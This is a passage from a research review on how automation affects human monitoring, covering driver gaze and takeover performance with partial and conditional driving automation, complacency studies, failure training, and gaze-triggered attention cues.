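Growing trust may contribute to this. The UK government's evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, found that trust in Level 2 systems generally rose with familiarity, and that drivers who overestimated their system tended to monitor it less. But practice and trust grow together here, as they did in the three-session MATB experiment.

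Automating the steering seems to matter more than automating the speed alone. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front but leaves the steering to the driver. In group C's first two weeks, drivers spent 18.7 percent of their time on other activities when using it, compared with 15.2 percent when driving by hand and 31.8 percent with Pilot Assist. In 2013, Llaneras and colleagues similarly found that people paid less attention to the road with several automated systems assisting them than with simpler assistance.

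### Hands-free systems

Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads but still require them to watch. According to Ford's *2025 BlueCruise trends*, customers in California drove more than 23 million miles with BlueCruise, one such system, in 2025, 51 percent more than in 2024. In April 2026, a press release from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics linked the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of fatal BlueCruise crashes to driver distraction. Mileage and crash data don't show how often drivers look away on an ordinary trip.

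Gaze data from hands-free cars are scarcer and older. In 2018 and 2019, 14 drivers in the Boston area each used a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a hands-free system, for a month. In the ten seconds before the system asked them to take over, they had both hands off the wheel 78 percent of the time, but about 80 percent of their glances were at the road. In the ten seconds after the request, the share of glances at the road fell to 69 percent because drivers looked at the instrument panel, presumably to find out what had happened. The 80 percent is partly a result of monitoring, since a camera in the car watches the driver's face and triggers an alert if the driver looks away too much.

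Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, found no relation between whether Autopilot users held the wheel and whether they looked at the road. The drivers fell into two types, those who mostly kept their hands on the wheel and those who mostly kept them off.

Drivers' own accounts are less reassuring. *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* reports a survey of about 600 regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things with the system on than when driving unassisted. Users of Super Cruise and Autopilot were especially likely to report activities that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Being allowed to let go of the wheel cannot fully explain this, because Autopilot required drivers to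 keep applying force to it. Owners of different makes may also differ in temperament, and people may not know how often they look away.

### Level 3 driving

At Level 3, drivers look at the road far less if they have something more interesting to look at. In Pipkorn and colleagues' study of take-over requests on public roads, drivers directed 41.2 percent of their gaze at the road during automated driving, compared with 75.4 percent during manual driving.

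A simulator experiment without such distractions gave a different result. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) had 34 people wear eye-tracking glasses and drive through towns, countryside and motorway traffic, handing control to a Level 3 car and taking it back several times. The drivers had no phone or game, and the tablet beside them showed only information about the drive, such as the speed limit and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. The table shows how long they looked at each area when the car was driving, relative to manual driving.

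| Area | Looking time, automated relative to manual |
|---|---|
| View through the windscreen | 1.14 times (not significant) |
| Tablet | 1.6 times |
| Speedometer | 0.33 times |
| Central mirror | 1.6 times |

Drivers in Cai and colleagues' study looked through the windscreen at least as much when the car was driving as when they drove by hand, which casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that manual driving drew attention to the environment. The researchers also conclude that automation drew attention to the tablet, which is correct, but the amounts were small. In their statistical model, drivers looked at the tablet for only about 1 percent as long as they looked through the windscreen when driving by hand, and still under 2 percent when the car was driving. Under automation, time spent looking at the speedometer fell by much more than time spent looking at the tablet rose.

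Drivers may still have watched the road less. The windscreen area combined the road with the landscape on either side, so looking at the fields counted the same as looking at the car in front. A separate result for the road would settle this, and the researchers had drawn the road as its own area before merging it with the others.

The contrast with Pipkorn and colleagues' drivers fits the MATB results, where people detected nearly all failures when monitoring was their only task. Automation may lead drivers to look away from the road mainly when it frees them to do something more interesting. The two studies also differ in many other ways; for example, only one took place in real traffic.

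Trust affects how often Level 3 drivers check the car, too. In 2016, Hergeth and colleagues gave 35 people a visually demanding task during simulated highly automated driving. Those who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less often, and people monitored less as their trust grew over the session. Everybody had the same competing task, so differences in workload are a less likely explanation than on the open road, but practice could explain the change over the session.

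Cai and colleagues asked drivers for a single trust rating at the end and compared it with many gaze measures. People with high trust tended to look longer and more often at the tablet while the car was driving. But of the 78 relationships between trust and gaze that they tested, eight were significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about four. They also conclude that trusting drivers paid less attention to the speedometer and the mirror, but none of the speedometer results was significant, and the only significant mirror result was that trusting drivers took longer to first look at it.

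### When is a glance away from the road a lapse?

A Level 2 driver has to look away from the road to check the mirrors, the speed and whether the automation is still on. Under Ahlström and colleagues' proposal to classify glances by purpose, these glances would not count against the driver. Such checks could account for some of the 13 percent of glance time that Gaspar and Carney's drivers spent on the instrument panel. Russell and colleagues found ten glances of more than two seconds at the instrument panel when drivers had no other task, eight of them with both features on. But these checks cannot explain the long glances in Morando and colleagues' data, since drivers made fewer driving-related glances with Autopilot on.

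Even a glance made for a good reason can last too long. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has 0.9 metres on each side. If the steering fails and the car drifts sideways at 0.5 metres a second, it reaches the line in 1.8 seconds. A driver who began a two-second look at the instrument panel as the drift started will look up to find the car already crossing the line, and how dangerous that is depends on what is in the next lane.

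Looking away more on an empty motorway could be a sensible adaptation. With no traffic nearby, fewer things can go wrong and a small drift does less harm. The car also makes the small steering corrections that would otherwise require the driver to look back at the road. An ideal observer would look less often in these conditions, as with any display where problems become rarer. Reagan and colleagues cite evidence that drivers tend to start other activities when they see no threat ahead.

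The main objection, drawn from the same evidence, is that a new threat becomes more likely the longer the driver looks away. The driver knows the road was empty at the last look, but not whether a stationary car has since come into view. Missing it at motorway speed could cause enormous harm to the driver and possibly to others. The driver also gives up little by watching the road, because no other safety task competes for the time. Looking away mostly relieves boredom, which can justify a brief glance but hardly a long one at a phone.

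Researchers could test whether drivers are adapting by tracking how their glances away from the road change with traffic while the automation stays on. Drivers who adapt well should shorten these glances as vehicles get closer and look up before junctions and roadworks. If the glances stay as long in heavy traffic, an empty road does not explain them. At Level 3, the driver does not need to watch for traffic, junctions or roadworks, but must notice a request to take over and be ready to act on it.

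## Does a driver's gaze predict the response when the automation fails?

Looking away from the road is dangerous if it makes drivers respond too late when the automation fails. Whether it does depends partly on the type of failure, because different failures require drivers to notice different things.

In a silent failure, the driver has to notice without a warning that the car is drifting or closing on the vehicle ahead. A takeover request usually comes with a sound the driver can hear while looking elsewhere, but the driver then has to look at the road to decide what to do. The automation may also be working as designed but encounter a hazard it was never built to handle, such as an object its sensors do not detect. The car's manual may even mention this limitation. The driver has to see the hazard and also realise that the car will not react to it.

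| Event | What the driver must notice | Example of the time available |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | The car is leaving its path or getting too close to another vehicle | 1.9 s on a motorway bend |
| Takeover request or other alert | The alert, then the traffic | 6 s in a Leeds simulator experiment |
| Hazard the automation cannot handle | The hazard, and that the car is not reacting | 3 s in a Volvo test-track experiment |

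The first time is an illustration. Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph (v = 31.3 metres a second) and its steering goes straight just as a bend with a radius R of 1,000 metres begins. After t seconds, the car is off its path by about

v²t² / 2R = 0.49t² metres

In a lane 3.65 metres wide, the middle of the car reaches the lane line after 1.9 seconds.

### Silent failures

In 1999, de Waard and colleagues had 20 people ride in a simulated car on an automated highway. At one point, the automation failed to react to a merging car, and the driver had to take over to avoid coming extremely close to it. Only half the drivers took over, though with so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. The researchers recorded driving behaviour, heart rate and the drivers' own ratings, which cannot show whether the other drivers overlooked the merging car or saw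 it and waited for the automation to brake. Some of the test rides also involved following a quarter of a second behind another car, so a very small gap may have looked less alarming than on an ordinary road.

Twenty years later, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, recorded where drivers looked around the time of silent automation failures. (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks.) Thirty people used hands-off Level 2 automation in the University of Leeds driving simulator. On each of two 12-minute motorway drives, the automation switched itself off six times, three times on bends and three on straight road. The only signs were a slight sideways movement of the car and a changed symbol on the dashboard. On both drives, people read aloud words on roadside signs, which gave them a reason to watch the road. On one drive, they also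 searched for upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen.

| | Signs only | Signs and arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations on the road, 10 s before failure | 75% | 34% |
| Fixations on the road, 2 s after failure | 64% | 54% |
| Fixations on the dashboard display, 10 s before failure | 19% | 9% |
| Fixations on the dashboard display, 2 s after failure | 33% | 25% |
| Times the middle of the car left the lane | 15 | 35 |

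Drivers eventually took over after all 360 failures, but they left the lane after about 20 percent of failures with the arrows task, compared with about 8 percent without it. They also took longer to respond with the task, averaging 2.18 seconds instead of 1.49, although the paper prints the longer time beside the condition without the task, apparently by mistake.

This is better evidence than a finding that drivers who choose to look away respond later, because the same people did both drives and the experimenters imposed the arrows task. But the task occupied people's minds and one of their hands as well as their eyes. Louw and colleagues also compared whole drives rather than individual failures. They do not report whether drivers responded sooner when they happened to be looking at the road as a failure began, which would test gaze more directly.

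A quick response did not always keep the car in its lane. Drivers took over faster on bends (1.52 seconds) than on straight road (2.41 seconds), probably because it is easier to notice a car going off course on a bend. But 32 of the 50 lane departures happened on bends, where drivers had more steering to correct.

The experimenters had told the drivers that the automation would fail and that they should take over when they noticed a failure. The drivers had little reason to wait to see whether the car would recover, so the experiment shows how looking away affects people who are already prepared to act.

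### Takeover requests and other alerts

A second Leeds experiment used an alert that left the decision to the driver. In *Were they in the loop during automated driving?*, Louw, Madigan and colleagues (2017) had 75 people use Level 2 automation on a simulated motorway. For about a minute and a half before each of six events, light or heavy fog hid the road from some drivers, while others kept a clear view. Some also answered quiz questions or repeated numbers. The view then cleared, and a tone and a flashing symbol signalled that the automation was uncertain. In two of the events, the car ahead braked hard three seconds later, and the driver would collide with it after another three seconds unless they took over.

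Nineteen drivers crashed the first time this happened, including nine of the 30 who could not see the road before the alert and ten of the other 45. Crash numbers did not differ significantly between the five groups, but with 15 drivers in each, only a large difference would have been significant.

Gaze after the alert was more informative. In the first two seconds, drivers who crashed directed only 51 percent of their fixations at the centre of the road. Drivers who avoided a crash directed 70.5 percent there in the first second and 84 percent in the next. The pattern reversed in the third second, when drivers who crashed directed 97 percent of their fixations there and those who avoided a crash directed 71 percent.

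The early difference is better supported, because the reversal would not remain significant after a strict correction for comparing six separate seconds. Drivers who found the car ahead sooner presumably had more time to prepare. Those who avoided a crash may then have looked less at the road centre because they were checking whether they could change lanes. Looking straight ahead in the last few seconds can therefore accompany a worse outcome. Averaging over all six seconds hides this, and the two groups' averages did not differ significantly.

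Louw and Merat (2017), in *Are you in the loop?*, analysed how widely 60 drivers, apparently making up four of the same five groups, spread their gaze. Heavy fog made drivers look around more, while the quiz concentrated their gaze. Once the fog cleared and the alert sounded, all the groups looked around in a similar way. An alert can evidently redirect gaze quickly, whatever the driver was looking at before, but a quarter of drivers still crashed.

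On real roads, a takeover request can itself draw drivers' eyes away from the traffic. *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, examined the month-long Cadillac drives in which people mostly watched the road with Super Cruise on. Drivers received 265 takeover requests in 5,514 miles. In the 187 cases that could be analyzed, they looked to the instrument panel after the request, and their longest looks at the road became much shorter. The longest 15 percent lasted more than about 6.6 seconds before the request and more than about 1.8 seconds after it.

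Drivers took 2.4 seconds to resume steering when they had both hands off the wheel and 1.8 seconds when they had at least one hand on it. Some of the difference may be the time needed to reach for the wheel. Gershon and colleagues did not test whether drivers who had been looking away took longer, so the Super Cruise data cannot establish a link between gaze and response time. The situation was also fairly forgiving, because adaptive cruise control kept controlling the speed after 89 percent of the requests.

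Other experiments suggest that a task occupying the driver's eyes and hands modestly delays takeover. In a review by Zhang and colleagues, cited in Louw and colleagues' silent-failure paper, drivers took over after an average of 3.12 seconds with such a task and 2.54 seconds with no other task.

### Crashing while looking at the obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on a Swedish test track in which 21 of 76 drivers hit a stationary object although they were looking at it.

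*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the same 76 drivers in detail. They supervised a Volvo that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a safety driver in the back seat. For 30 minutes, the Volvo followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour without trouble. The car ahead then suddenly left the lane, revealing either an inflatable car or a garbage bag about three seconds before impact. Drivers could have glimpsed the object earlier, from a crest about 11 seconds away, before the car ahead hid it again. The Volvo did not brake, steer around the object or give a warning.

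The researchers varied the object and whether drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. Neither made much difference to the number of crashes.

| | Inflatable car | Garbage bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel required | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Hands off the wheel allowed | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 12 of 46 (26%) |

With groups this small, the hands-on requirement could still have raised or lowered the crash rate by 15 percentage points. But it clearly did not make drivers safe, and they did not steer significantly earlier when they had to keep their hands on the wheel.

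75 of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Even so, about a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked. This resembles the MATB experiment in which people missed failures on gauges laid over the target they were watching, except that the drivers had a large object directly ahead of them.

Drivers also had time to notice the object. They showed surprise about 8.5 seconds before reaching the inflatable car and 6.5 seconds before reaching the bag, probably because the car was bigger. If seeing the object late had been the main problem, the extra two seconds should have helped drivers steer earlier for the car, but there was no significant difference in when they steered.

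Drivers' expectations of the car made a bigger difference. Afterwards, drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the object, and the researchers compared 46 people with high trust and 26 with low trust. Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the object. The low-trust drivers then steered 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before. At 70 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 16 metres in that 0.8 seconds. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

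The difference is far too large to be chance, but the drivers gave their ratings after hitting or avoiding the object. Someone who has just failed to steer may say "I trusted the car" because it is the obvious explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association. The timing of the drivers' reactions is less open to this bias because the researchers coded it from video.

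An experiment with adaptive cruise control supports the role of expectation without relying on such ratings. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues compared drivers using adaptive cruise control with drivers using ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed and never brakes for traffic. When the car ahead braked and the adaptive system silently failed, its users braked later than the drivers with ordinary cruise control. Both groups could see the car ahead getting closer, but only the adaptive system's users had reason to think their own car would respond.

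The proposed explanation involves looming, the growth of an object's image as the object approaches. A driver who expects the automation to brake will tolerate more looming before stepping in. Looming increases very quickly just before a collision. When a driver is 60 metres from a car 1.8 metres wide and closing at 70 kilometres an hour, the car's image grows by about 0.6 degrees a second. At 30 metres, it grows four times as fast, and the driver has only a second and a half left. Waiting to see whether the automation will brake may therefore feel reasonable until it is almost too late.

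Lack of practice at steering could add to the delay. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers looked further ahead when steering was automatic, but swerved more widely and came closer to a collision after taking over to avoid an obstacle. People who steer by hand continually adjust their steering to what they see. Automation interrupts this coordination, and looking at the road may not restore it at once.

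### Why reminders did not prevent the crashes

Drivers in the Volvo experiments received a reminder if they looked away for too long or too often. A researcher in the back seat watched their eyes on video and triggered the messages, which became more insistent if drivers ignored them. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road. But a message to look at the road does not tell a driver that the car will fail to brake for the object ahead.

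Explicit instructions did not solve this either. Sixty of the drivers had classroom training, the other 16 had written instructions, and the researchers told all of them that they might have to intervene for an object in the lane. Yet 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. They may have given more weight to the car's half an hour of faultless driving than to the warning.

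Gaze earlier in the drive still helped predict crashes. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the whole drive for 54 of the participants. They found three warning signs of a later crash: looking little at the road ahead, keeping the gaze unusually concentrated when looking there, and responding slowly to reminders. An algorithm using all three was very accurate at identifying the drivers who crashed. It needs testing on new drivers, because a rule fitted to 54 people can partly reflect their peculiarities.

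The most common sign among drivers who crashed was looking little at the road, which 70 percent of them did. Drivers who expected the car to cope likely saw less need to watch the road during the preceding half hour, so their gaze would predict the crash because it reflected that expectation. Looking little at the road cannot have stopped them from seeing the object, since they were looking at it by the end.

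### What changes after the first failure

In the Leeds experiment with fog, there were 19 crashes the first time the car ahead braked and 4 the second time. By then the drivers knew that their own car could fail and what the alert could mean, but they had also practised taking over, so we cannot credit the improvement to expectation alone.

Response times fell with repetition in the silent-failure experiment too, from an average of 2.21 seconds for the first failure in a set of three to 1.57 seconds for the third. Louw and colleagues found no change in where people looked across the repetitions, though the large difference in gaze between driving with and without the arrows task could have hidden a small change. Still, it seems drivers can respond faster without watching the road much more.

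In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 50 people who each made four simulator drives in a Level 3 car that began following the vehicle ahead too closely. The car warned them in two drives and gave no warning in the other two. Before the experiment, 74 percent agreed to some extent that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, but only 28 percent did afterwards. Immediately after each drive, they also reported less trust if the car had not warned them (3.9 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale). The paper does not report gaze or response times, so it shows that expectations can change quickly but not that people then act sooner.

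All these experiments exposed drivers to several failures in a short time. A commuter whose automation has worked without failing for months is more like the Volvo drivers before their first obstacle, and may respond much more slowly than someone facing a sixth simulated failure.

### When does looking away matter most?

A driver can respond late because they see the problem late, take a while to recognise it, or wait to act. Looking away mainly delays seeing, and by no more than the length of the glance. If a failure starts at a random moment during a two-second glance away, the driver will look up one second later on average and two seconds later at most. Waiting for the car to act has no such limit, as the drivers who never steered show.

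Off-road gaze should predict a late response when evidence of the failure is visible only on the road, the driver has just a few seconds to act, and the driver will step in as soon as something looks wrong. A silent steering failure on a bend meets these conditions, particularly if the driver already suspects that the automation is unreliable. An audible takeover request should make gaze less predictive by ending the glance early, though the driver still needs time to take in the traffic.

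The driver's expectations matter more when the hazard is in plain view and looks like something the car can handle. Most of the Volvo drivers who crashed were looking ahead just beforehand, so a camera that checks only where the driver is looking at that moment would not have flagged them. The pattern of their glances over the previous half hour would have been a better warning.

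## Can training, display design or gaze-triggered cues restore looking?

The Volvo crashes and the experiments with central and overlaid gauges showed that directing someone's eyes to a display is only part of a remedy. People also have to catch more failures without neglecting their other tasks too much. Few studies have measured looking, failure detection and performance on other tasks together.

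### Handing the task back for a while

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants do the same combination of tasks as in the 1993 experiment, with the gauges automated, over three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took manual control of the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set criterion did so. The control groups kept the automation throughout.

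All groups caught few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had taken over the gauges caught significantly more. The result from the group in which everybody took over is better evidence, because people selected for a poor score tend to do better next time even if nothing changes.

These results concern detection, so they don't show whether people looked more or became better at recognising a failure. More looking probably explains at least part of the effect, since in a 90-minute experiment by Avril, Cegarra and colleagues, planned periods of manual control slowed the decline in looking.

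Shorter returns to manual control seem to help less. In *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) studied 54 undergraduates who did four 25-minute sessions on the MATB. Half of them repeatedly took over the monitoring for five minutes, with about 20 minutes of automation in between. They caught more malfunctions, and caught them faster, while monitoring by hand, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short. With 27 people per group, the study may also have been too small to detect a moderate lasting benefit.

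During manual periods, an operator who faces 16 malfunctions in ten minutes has to catch 14 just to match unmonitored software that is 87.5 percent reliable. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) adds that taking, giving up or resuming manual control burdens people each time, which makes constant cycling between manual and automated control a poor long-term strategy.

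Adaptive automation shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies published since 2000 and found that adaptive automation had a modest benefit for safety and failure management (g = 0.30, 95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). If scores follow a bell curve, someone using adaptive automation would do better than someone without it about 58 percent of the time. Systems that switched when the operator's performance dropped had the smallest and least consistent benefits. But many of the systems took work away from a busy operator, which is the opposite of handing a task back, so the average is weak evidence about the effect of manual periods in particular.

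Control rooms can involve operators without a full handover. In its review of adaptive automation, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the plans of NuScale, a reactor company, as of 2016. The automated start-up runs in several sequences, and operators verify that each one went correctly before starting the next. Their next action therefore depends on a reading, as it does for a pilot who holds altitude by hand. However, these checks can catch only problems that are still visible when a sequence ends, and the NRC describes the design without reporting a test of how well operators monitor it.

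### Training with failures

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects both experts and novices and that ordinary practice does not cure it. This may be because practice with automation that works mostly teaches people that checking turns up nothing. Trainers can change that lesson by making the automation fail during practice.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail. During training, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for half the students. For the other half, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenters told these students after each training unit how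 well they had detected the faults.

The students then worked for another 100 minutes, during which the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. The system's readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers could count checks without an eye tracker. A click takes more effort than a glance, so these numbers may not apply to displays that are always visible.

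| | Warned only | Warned and trained with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the aid's first miss | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked its second miss | 22% | 18% |
| Students who followed its one false diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

Students whose training included misses checked about a third more often, and were far less likely to overlook the first miss, than students trained without them. By the second miss, the other group had almost caught up. They had apparently learned from one failure most of what the training would have taught them, but the training still matters where the first failure could be a disaster.

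It is less clear that the extra checking caused the improvement. Students who caught the first miss had not checked significantly more than those who overlooked it. The percentages imply that this comparison included only 21 students, so it could easily have failed to detect a real difference, but the training may also have made students quicker to recognise a bad reading. The results also omit performance on the two side tasks that students had to keep up, so it is unknown whether the extra checking made them worse at those tasks.

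The last row of the table shows that the benefit was narrow, since training with missed alarms did not make students check the aid's diagnoses more. Bahner and colleagues report the reverse pattern from a 2006 experiment, in which students trained with false diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check more while the aid was silent. In the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, by contrast, people seemed to form one opinion of a whole system of three displays with unequal reliability. The feedback during training may explain the difference, since people who learn which function failed can adjust their checking of that function. Trainers should therefore stage a failure of every function they want operators to check.

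In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found that failures of such an aid affected people more than experience of it working properly did. They varied how long people used the aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second.

Variable-priority training instead targets how people divide their attention. Trainees practise several tasks together while the instructor keeps changing which one matters most, so that they learn to shift attention deliberately. Metzger and colleagues applied it to complacency in 2000 and studied performance and eye movements. The training is plausible because priorities affected how much students looked at the gauges in the task-priority experiment by Sato and colleagues. But it is useful only if people still divide their attention well once the instructor stops setting the priorities.

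### Telling operators when failures are likely

Automation often fails more in some conditions than in others, and an operator who knows this can look at it mostly when failures are more likely. After replicating the 1993 experiment, Bagheri and Jamieson studied this kind of automation in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (2004).

The simple model of rare failures can be used to estimate roughly what the information is worth. The table applies the model to software that leaves either two or seven failures in each ten-minute block, and keeps the earlier assumptions, including that a miss is as bad as 100 looks.

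| Ideal operator | Looks, 2-failure block | Looks, 7-failure block | Average looks | Average failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the average | 121 | 121 | 121 | 0.6 |
| Knows which kind of block it is | 72 | 147 | 110 | 0.6 |

The informed operator misses no fewer failures but makes 9 percent fewer looks, and can use those looks for other tasks. In the two-failure blocks, this operator looks much less and catches a smaller share of failures. A researcher who judged the information by whether it increased looking would conclude that it had backfired.

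Designers can also show operators what the automation is doing and why. Johnson found that people who used systems that did this had better-calibrated trust. NuScale's design puts a red box around the icon of an automated sequence that has failed. This makes a failure easy to spot, but only if the software detects it. Operators also have to understand what they see, as Sarter and colleagues' study of autopilot mode labels showed.

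### Cues triggered by gaze

An alarm sounds whether or not the operator has already seen the problem. A gaze-triggered system instead tracks the operator's eyes, compares their gaze with a rule for what they should have seen by now, and shows a cue if they have broken the rule. Designers therefore have to decide how often people ought to look and build that into the software. Three systems use the following rules.

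| System | When it prompts | Who set the rule | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for mission commanders | An important change goes unseen for 3 seconds | The researchers | Message, colour change or blinking |
| ICUa | A task has been outside its limits for 2 seconds and the person is looking elsewhere | The developers | Highlight around the task and an arrow where the person is looking |
| A-PiMod | A display goes unseen for too long in that phase of flight | One pilot | Coloured notification on a tablet |

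The first two systems respond only after the software recognises an event, so they can help an operator who overlooks a problem it has recognised, but not with a silent failure. A-PiMod's rule depends on the time since the last look, so it can prompt a pilot to check a display even when nothing seems wrong, which could expose a failure that no software has detected.

Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested the commanders' tool with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each student used three simulated drones to protect a convoy, once with the tool and once without. Their scores were significantly higher with the tool (p = 0.013). The scores depended on the convoy's health, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes.

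Only students who did the run without the tool first showed a clear improvement. Practice could produce this pattern even if the tool helped everyone equally. These students would have had both practice and the tool on their second run, raising their score. When students began with the tool, practice would have helped their later run without it, cancelling out the tool's benefit in the comparison. If so, the average over both orders is a fair estimate of what the tool adds. But the experiment can't rule out that the tool mainly helps people who already know the task, a possibility Jei and colleagues also consider.

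The tool did not work by making students look more, since the number of fixations did not change significantly on any of the four areas analysed. Students spent less time looking at the bar that showed the convoy's health, probably because a convoy under less attack needs less checking. This was one of two significant results among 16 gaze comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. Longer and more frequent fixations on the critical areas were associated with worse scores. Oddly, 88 percent of the students said they had not noticed the cues. They may have taken them for ordinary messages, and a message that a drone has been destroyed is useful regardless of where the student had been looking.

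An experiment with ICUa, which reproduces three MATB tasks, was less encouraging. People did every task by hand for three minutes at a time. Among the 13 people whose data allowed the comparison, tasks were outside their limits for an average of 67 seconds with the cues and 72 seconds without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The true effect could be anywhere from 23 seconds better to 13 seconds worse, based on the reported statistics, so the experiment was too small to show that the cues are useless. The cues also did not clearly change how people divided their looking among the tasks.

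Some people left the ICUa cues on the screen for a long time, up to 17 seconds for the gauges, although looking at the task would have removed them. At the harder setting, at least one task was outside its limits 67 percent of the time even without cues. People that busy may already know that the gauges need attention, and an arrow does not give them more time to respond.

### A rule based on time since the last look

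A-PiMod was a European research project on cockpits in which pilots and automation work as a team. Fortmann, Suck and colleagues, in *Developing a Feedback System to Augment Monitoring Performance of Aircraft Pilots*, describe its monitoring system, which gives every display a score for how much it demands attention:

demand = (a × relevance) × (1 − b × attendedness)

Relevance runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the phase of flight. Attendedness is 1 just after a look and falls to 0 when the display reaches its maximum neglect time. (The paper defines attendedness as neglect time divided by maximum neglect time, which would run the wrong way, so one minus that ratio must be what the designers intended.) With both weights, a and b, set to 1, the formula becomes

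demand = relevance × time since last look / maximum neglect time

For climb, the pilot who supplied the values gave the primary flight display, which shows attitude, speed and altitude, a relevance of 1.0 and a limit of 15 seconds. After 12 seconds without a look, its demand is 0.8. For cruise, the relevance is 0.7 and the limit is 120 seconds, so its demand after 12 seconds is only 0.07.

A-PiMod's approach resembles Carbonell's queueing model, but Carbonell based risk on how fast a reading drifts and how serious an error would be. A-PiMod's scores come from one person's opinion, which Fortmann and colleagues concede is not very reliable. Its limits on the time between looks also suit only some failures. A pilot who looked at a display every 120 seconds would miss about 92 percent of faults visible for ten seconds. If the fault stays until somebody corrects it, a two-minute limit could be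 reasonable in cruise.

Fortmann and colleagues planned a simulator test in which pilots would be told to neglect certain displays, to see whether the system detected it. This would test the eye tracker and the detection rule, but not whether the system restores looking, because a pilot who is pretending to be distracted will find it easy to respond to a prompt. The designers also expected problems with tracking eyes in dark cockpits, prompting experienced pilots who had good reason to look less, and giving individual feedback to two pilots who share a display.

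The scenario came from the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, whose crew were preoccupied with a burnt-out indicator light and did not notice that the autopilot had disconnected. An altitude alert sounded as the aircraft descended, but the crew flew on into the Everglades, and 101 of the 176 people on board died. A prompt about a neglected display has to draw attention away from whatever caused the neglect.

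### Shortening the longest gaps

A prompt can work without increasing total looking time by much. The imagined operator C missed half of the ten-second failures because of a single 35-second gap between looks. Suppose a system prompts C after nine seconds without a look, and C responds within a second. Three extra half-second looks would break up the long gap, and C would miss no ten-second failure that a single look can reveal. The share of time C spends looking at the gauges would rise only from 10 to 12.5 percent. If C used the extra 1.5 seconds to lengthen existing looks instead, C would still miss almost as many failures.

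Almost every prompt would make the operator look and find nothing. An operator who looked at the gauges every ten seconds would look about 60 times in a ten-minute block to find two failures. Drone pilots whose alert often gave false alarms became slow to look at the gauges, and operators might respond to prompts in the same way. A longer limit would annoy them less, but they would miss more short failures. The right limit depends on how long a failure stays visible, how often failures occur and how much worse a miss is than an interruption. The normative models of sampling use these quantities, but none of the three systems calculates its limit from them.

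## Do driver monitoring and attention reminders keep eyes on the road?

Cars with partial automation already use a sensor and a timer to prompt drivers who seem to have stopped supervising, a job that a researcher did in the Volvo test-track experiments. Some of these sensors do not measure gaze.

### From sensor to warning

A steering-wheel sensor detects either touch or torque, which is turning force. A torque sensor registers a hand only if it moves the wheel. Drivers may therefore get a warning when they are watching the road with a hand resting on the wheel, and may avoid one while reading a message if they nudge the wheel with a knee.

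A camera-based system films the driver's face and estimates where the head and eyes are pointing. It starts a timer when the driver's gaze leaves the areas they should be watching. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, distinguishes two kinds of movement in its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). In "owl" movements the head turns and the eyes follow, while in "lizard" movements only the eyes move. A system that has lost track of the eyes and follows only the head will miss lizard movements. Dark sunglasses, a hat, a long fringe or a hand at the top of the wheel can block the camera's view. The protocol allows some systems to stop working in these conditions, but they must notify the driver within ten seconds.

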